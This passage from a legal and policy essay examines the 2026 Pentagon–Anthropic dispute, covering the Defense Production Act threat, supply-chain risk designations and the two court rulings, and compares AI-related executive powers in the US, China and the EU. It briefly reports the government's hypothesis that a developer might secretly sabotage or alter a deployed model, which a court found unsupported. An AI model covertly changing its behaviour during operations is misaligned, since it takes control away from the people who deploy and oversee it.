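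Changing the contract does not change what a model has been trained to refuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. If the military had wanted help with something Claude was trained to refuse, it might have needed Anthropic to train a different model.

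That would look much more like an order for a new product, which a company may normally reject. Some agencies have claimed that the Act lets the government force companies to make things they do not ordinarily make. Baker responds that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The government could cite the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology.

Rozenshtein compares such an order with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress had not granted the power. The Pentagon would have started from a stronger position, because the FBI had relied on a general statute about court orders, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly lets the government compel companies. But the Pentagon would also have faced the objection that a developer expresses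 values by training a model, so an order to remove them might violate the First Amendment. The FBI's case did not resolve that question, and Rozenshtein calls it unsettled. He also expects courts to apply the major questions doctrine, but only three of the six justices in the majority in the tariff case relied on it, so that case is an uncertain guide.

Hegseth appears to have wanted Claude without the contract limits, and he had an arguable case for getting it. He might not have needed to win that case, because defying an order under the Act risks criminal penalties, and the possibility of an order can be enough to change a company's behaviour. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. Anthropic refused anyway, but a formal order would have been harder to defy. Rozenshtein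 expected that the company would comply with one under protest and go straight to court.

### The two procurement laws

Hegseth made two designations, and Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that they rest on separate statutes. Both statutes concern the security of what the government buys. They let officials exclude a supplier but not force it to supply anything.

The older law, section 3252 of the defence title of the U.S. Code, dates from the defence act for 2011, when Congress was worried about malicious code and counterfeit parts in military computer systems. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national-security systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert them. He must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must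 also tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered.

Section 3252 does not let the secretary ban a supplier from other agencies, or stop defence contractors from dealing with it on unrelated work. The government's lawyers soon retreated from Hegseth's post. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for other customers. A contractor could also use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national-security system, unless the Pentagon separately told it not to.

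The Pentagon based the other designation on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog Notice & Comment calls "rarely used". *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that an excluded supplier has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

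### The California ruling

Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation were retaliation for speech that the First Amendment protects. Michael's memorandum had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment the day after Amodei's public refusal, before officials had made the findings the law requires.

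The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Judge Lin did not accept this, because the Pentagon had worked within the same limits for two years and praised the product. Hegseth first mentioned a supply-chain risk only after the press had reported the dispute.

Judge Lin also examined the security argument. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". But the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government no longer claimed that it could. The government argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. She answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it.

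The judge held that section 3252 targets covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly about a contract. Hegseth had also told Congress that no milder measure would work, but he had not discussed any. The government conceded that no law supported his ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. The judge also found that the company should have received notice of the accusations and a chance to answer them before the government acted.

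Judge Lin treated Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence against him, reasoning that he could hardly have believed Anthropic was a saboteur if he had proposed, days earlier, to treat it as essential to national security. The two positions are not quite contradictory, since the military can value a tool and still worry about what its maker might do with it. But someone who feared sabotage would have had little reason to force the suspected saboteur to provide the software.

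Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the government's position for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned group. Thayer agreed that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security", but objected that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is a good reason not to sign the contract, and Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers, but it does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude.

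### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control over how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

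At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao emphasised how unpredictable AI is. Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen Henderson, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026).

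On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 law or the Constitution, because balancing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. The majority found "ample support" for his conclusion that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

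The two courts applied different statutes. The 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by any person, so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. But both considered the First Amendment, and on that issue they disagreed about how far judges should trust the Pentagon's account of its motives.

The appeals court's concern about unpredictable models applies equally to Anthropic's competitors. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left distrust of the company as its only reason for treating Anthropic differently. It could argue that a developer with strong views about military uses has an unusual motive to train those views into its next model, but nobody produced evidence that Anthropic had secretly done so or planned to. The case therefore depends largely on whether a secretary may act on distrust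 alone, and whether it matters that the distrust arose from public criticism.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet answered when he wrote on 20 November, so the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its systems.

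Some parts of the government were working with Anthropic again within two months of Trump's order. In April White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using the model.

### War language without a race

Officials used the language of war throughout the dispute. Trump wrote that he would not let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how the military "fights and wins wars". Hegseth said that "warfighters" would never be hostages to the "ideological whims of Big Tech". Unlike the phrase "war on poverty", this language referred to real soldiers and operations, and the dispute was about what the military could do with a product it was using.

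In California, Judge Lin quoted both posts as evidence of retaliation, which hurt the government's case. The appeals court in Washington counted an actual conflict, presumably the fighting with Iran, in the government's favor, at least when it weighed the harm of suspending the designation. Neither court required the government to show that AI itself was an emergency.

Competition with China played little part in the dispute. The reasons Judge Lin attributes to the government concern control of military operations and trust in a supplier, not the speed of American AI development. The AI race would have been an awkward argument for expelling a leading American developer. Bloomberg Law reported in February that the dispute threatened the Pentagon's own efforts to adopt more AI. The administration had told states not to burden AI companies because the country was in a race, but it was prepared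 to cost Anthropic billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, by the company's estimate.

### The Act's renewal and H.R. 7688

Hegseth made his threat under a law that was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding bill extended the law to 11 December but did not settle what the government may demand from an AI company. The bill also extended a law on sharing information about cyber threats to the same date, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

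The administration kept using the Act in the autumn. On 22 October Trump authorised Hegseth to support the production and refining of oil, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described new funding that month for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

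The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, the House bill that would tie priority orders to a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service says the change could narrow the president's discretion. In August it noted that the Senate had no matching bill.

The new condition would have somewhat constrained Hegseth in February. The government would have had to name an emergency that an order to Anthropic would address, and a general need for better military software would not have been enough. Anthropic could then have asked a court whether the order was related to that emergency.

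But presidents can meet the condition easily, because they decide what counts as a national emergency. A president who wanted to control an AI model might cite the 2015 emergency over cyberattacks, as Biden did for his proposed cloud rules, or declare a new one over AI. Presidents kept export controls going for years by declaring emergencies, which suggests that one would do the same for AI. If Congress requires a declaration for priority orders, presidents will probably declare more emergencies. The bill might still prevent some casual uses of Title I, since officials now place priority orders for routine defence purchases without an emergency.

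The bill would require the executive to declare an emergency before giving compulsory orders, but would let it spend more freely without one. It would remove the president's power to skip notifying Congress of large loans and loan guarantees during a national emergency, which would take away a reason to declare an emergency. But it would also double the threshold for those notices to $100 million and let the Act's fund carry over $2 billion of uncommitted money a year, up from $750 million. Purchases and subsidies above the threshold would no longer require an act of Congress.

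The bill's changes to Title I concern when the president may issue an order and who coordinates it. They do not settle whether he can remove the limits from an AI company's contract or make the company retrain a model. Rozenshtein argued in February that Congress should itself write rules for autonomous weapons and surveillance, because Anthropic would have had less reason to put its own rules into a contract if such rules had existed.

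## The same language in China and the European Union

American presidents have had to find a legal source for each power they claimed over AI, and courts and Congress have sometimes refused them. Officials in China and the European Union (EU) also describe AI as a matter of security and international competition, but they govern under very different rules. If this language were enough to create executive power, similar powers should have appeared in all three places.

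### One vocabulary, three networks of words

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares how the three governments write about AI. Securitization theory explains how an issue comes to count as a threat, and Guo and Zhang study how officials then turn that threat into procedures. They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles.

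Guo and Zhang turned each government's texts into a network, linking words that occurred within the same stretch of 15 words. To remove links that arise only because a word is common, they scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information, which is log[p(x,y) / p(x)p(y)] divided by −log p(x,y), where p(x,y) is the share of stretches that contain both words. A pair scores 0 if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they never appear apart. They dropped low-scoring pairs, but kept frequent links to a few essential words such as "AI" and "safety".

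They then took three measurements. The first, degree centrality, is the share of other words that a word is linked to, and they read it as a sign of what a government thinks it is governing. The second, eigenvector centrality, gives more weight to links with well-connected words, and they use it to identify the means of enforcement. The third identifies the words most closely tied to "safety", or in Chinese to *anquan*, which means both safety and security.

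| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan* (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | generated content (0.484) |
| Closest to "safety" or *anquan* | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify before sale, the United States treats it as a system whose risks each sector manages, and China treats it as infrastructure that the state must keep stable. Governments that agree on "AI safety" may therefore mean different things by the term.

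The European result has the best support. "Health" occurs in 975 stretches of the EU texts, and 715 of these also contain "safety". In the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability" each occur in only 15 stretches. Because the stretches overlap, a single use of a word falls into 15 of them. The finding that Americans understand safety as an engineering property may therefore depend on one use of each word. The only American document the study names is Biden's order, which is no longer in force.

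Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts record an ideal, which officials may not enforce. Their study has a more basic limit as evidence about executive power, because it measured the words around safety, not the language of competition, and did not count powers. The Chinese word for "filing" often appears near *anquan*, but that does not show whether an official may reject a filing. Guo and Zhang also go too far in arguing that the three governments are not competing over a single asset. The United States and China plainly want the same chips and engineers.

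### China's powers over AI developers

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, called AI a new focus of international competition and set a goal of leading the world in it by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should become self-reliant in AI and concentrate the nation's resources on advanced chips and basic software. Chinese officials speak differently to foreigners. China's Global AI Governance Initiative opposes forming exclusive groups to hold other countries back, and Chinese diplomats tend to present the race as an American idea.

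Since August 2023, companies in China offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. This is the best-known Chinese power over AI developers, and it has little to do with winning the AI race. In practice, filing works much like licensing, because companies wait for the regulator's acceptance before they launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, they must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of sampled answers must be acceptable. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

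The rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China. Biden's reporting requirement, by contrast, applied during training and did not cover whether a chatbot repeated forbidden political opinions. The Chinese government also softened its rules before adopting them. The draft of April 2023 covered research and required accurate output, while the final text three months later exempted research and required only effective measures to improve accuracy. ChatGPT had just overtaken Chinese companies, so competition probably helped loosen the rules, which fits Abiri's argument that rivals encourage each other to deregulate.

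The government uses other powers to direct the industry:

- **Investment.** In 2024 the state set up the third round of its national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Local governments run many smaller funds that favour the same industries.
- **Chips.** In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Washington was limiting what Nvidia could sell, and Beijing was limiting what Chinese companies could buy.
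- **Data.** Companies must pass a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, and the government has wide discretion over what counts as important.

Controls on staff are the latest to expand. On 15 September 2026 China introduced exit bans for citizens whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The rules also cover people who break technology-export regulations, and analysts worried about their broad scope, according to Pandey's *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans Over National & Tech Security Concerns* (2026). The Commerce Ministry is among the agencies that can stop someone from leaving. RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*, a Thai report that relies on the Japanese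 agency Kyodo, adds that the rules are aimed at executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies. It was not clear how officials would apply the rules.

For years, some leading AI researchers had needed permission to travel. By late September the restrictions covered start-up founders, managers and senior researchers at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, as well as their spouses and children, according to *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), an article in the Slovenian computing magazine Monitor. They need permission from the authorities in Beijing even for a short private trip.

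### Why China has not needed an emergency

Unlike American presidents, Chinese officials seldom need to declare an emergency to gain a power. A 2012 law already lets government departments stop citizens who might endanger "national security and interests" from leaving the country, even without an emergency. The new rules spell out how officials may use that power to protect technology. Other laws on national security, data and exports are about as broad, and the State Council can add regulations without asking the legislature.

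Chinese courts provide little resistance. A citizen can sue over some individual decisions but cannot ask a court to strike down the regulation behind them, and judges answer to the Communist Party. An engineer at DeepSeek has no recourse like the Michigan coal case, in which judges examined what the word "emergency" meant.

China's constitution provides for a state of emergency, but the government did not declare one in 2020, even when it locked down Wuhan, a city of eleven million people. It relied instead on ordinary public health and emergency-response laws. Counting declared emergencies would therefore make China look the most restrained of the three governments.

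The government faces few legal checks, but its freedom of action is still limited. It needs private companies to produce good models, and founders who expect to lose their passports may start their companies elsewhere. Its need for these companies and the risk of driving founders away may limit the government more than its courts do.

### Competitiveness and the AI Act

European leaders have used race language openly. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the AI race was "far from being over". The Commission, which is the EU's executive, had published a "competitiveness compass" the month before. Businesses increasingly cited competitiveness as a reason to relax the AI Act of 2024.

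The Act places its heaviest ordinary duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Their providers must manage risks, check their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled out a pause, but the Commission proposed a delay in November.

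The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Competitiveness was one reason for the delay. Another was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, which would have been a problem even without an AI race.

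The delay gave companies time but the Commission little new power. The Commission could not suspend the Act without the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers vote. It had proposed that the duties could start earlier if it decided that the standards were ready, but the legislators preferred fixed dates. The Commission could not bypass its legislature with anything comparable to Trump's order against state AI laws.

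### The crisis stage of the Chips Act

The EU's closest equivalent to American emergency authority over AI hardware is in the Chips Act, which came into force in September 2023. During a declared semiconductor crisis, the Commission can require a chip maker to fill an order for a critical sector before its other orders. Freshfields' *When Chips Run Short* (2026) sets out the two conditions for a crisis. A serious disruption must cause significant shortages of chips or their materials, and those shortages must stop the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products, with serious effects on sectors such as energy, health or defence. A proposed replacement for the Act would keep both conditions almost word for word.

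The Commission needs "concrete and reliable evidence" before it can propose a crisis stage, and the Council decides by qualified majority, normally at least 15 of the 27 countries, together representing at least 65 per cent of the population. The stage lasts at most a year unless the Council extends it. This is nearly the reverse of the American National Emergencies Act, which makes an emergency easy to declare and hard to end.

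The power also covers fewer companies than the Defense Production Act. An American priority order can go to any company that makes the product, whereas a European one can go only to a company that obtained a special status under the Chips Act or accepted the duty in return for public money. Four projects had the status by October 2025. Under the proposed replacement, a company would pay up to 1.5 per cent of its daily turnover for each working day that it disobeyed an order. A company could not receive an order that it was technically unable to carry out or that threatened its survival.

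The EU has never used these powers. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which covers the period to November 2025, found that no crisis stage had been activated, and Freshfields' account of the rules in August 2026 mentions none since. The Commission could not have issued a priority order anyway, because the factories that might receive one will not be operating until 2028 and the Commission had not adopted the necessary procedures when it finished the evaluation. Lotito's *The European Chips Act* (2026) reports that the EU's auditors had already found the crisis mechanisms "not yet ready for deployment".

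The disruptions that occurred did not meet the test, in some cases because they affected industries outside the listed sectors. This is awkward because the list names transport but not car manufacturing, and during the shortage that prompted the law, Germany's car output in 2021 was 34 per cent below its 2019 level.

The most serious disruption began on 30 September 2025, when the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to issue an order against Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in the Netherlands. The order let him block or reverse company decisions. China then restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia made silicon wafers in Europe but packaged many of them in China, so finished chips could not return to European customers. China eased the restrictions in early November, and the minister suspended his order later that month. Nexperia mostly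 makes simple components for cars and electronics, not AI chips. As in the American cases, the government used a statute from the Korean War period, but it justified the order without appealing to an AI race.

The Commission proposed the replacement, Chips Act 2.0, on 3 June 2026. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) says that rivalry and AI have "accelerated the race" to control choke points in chip supply. In a rehearsal in November 2025, officials from all 27 countries found that they needed a mandate to collect reliable data even to prevent a crisis. The proposal's most important change would let the Commission demand information from companies after an alert, before anyone had declared a crisis, and fine them up to €300,000 for incorrect or misleading answers. Companies that shared data through a new industry platform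 would not have to reply.

This would put into permanent law a compulsory power that now depends on a declared crisis, as Congress did on a much larger scale with export controls in 2018. But the Parliament and the Council have to agree first. On 28 October 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) still listed it as a proposal.

### Rivalry and institutions

This evidence suggests that the powers a government has depend much more on its existing institutions than on whether it talks about a race. The Commission talks about a race but has never been able to use its power to issue orders. Chinese officials avoid the word "race" in front of foreigners but can stop an engineer's children from leaving the country.

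Fear of losing technology to a rival is a good test because all three governments share it. The United States requires its citizens to obtain a licence before they support advanced chip production in China. China can stop its engineers from leaving the country. In the EU, the board that coordinates chip policy contributed to a report on the European Commission's behalf about leaks of chip-making technology, but national governments still decide whether to license a particular export.

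Institutions explain less about timing. China had the legal power to stop people from leaving long before 2026, and it extended the restrictions as competition with the United States intensified. This rivalry probably influenced when the government acted and whom it restricted, even though the government did not need it to obtain the power. Three governments are also too few to isolate the effect of institutions, especially since the EU has far fewer leading AI developers to protect or restrain than China or the United States.
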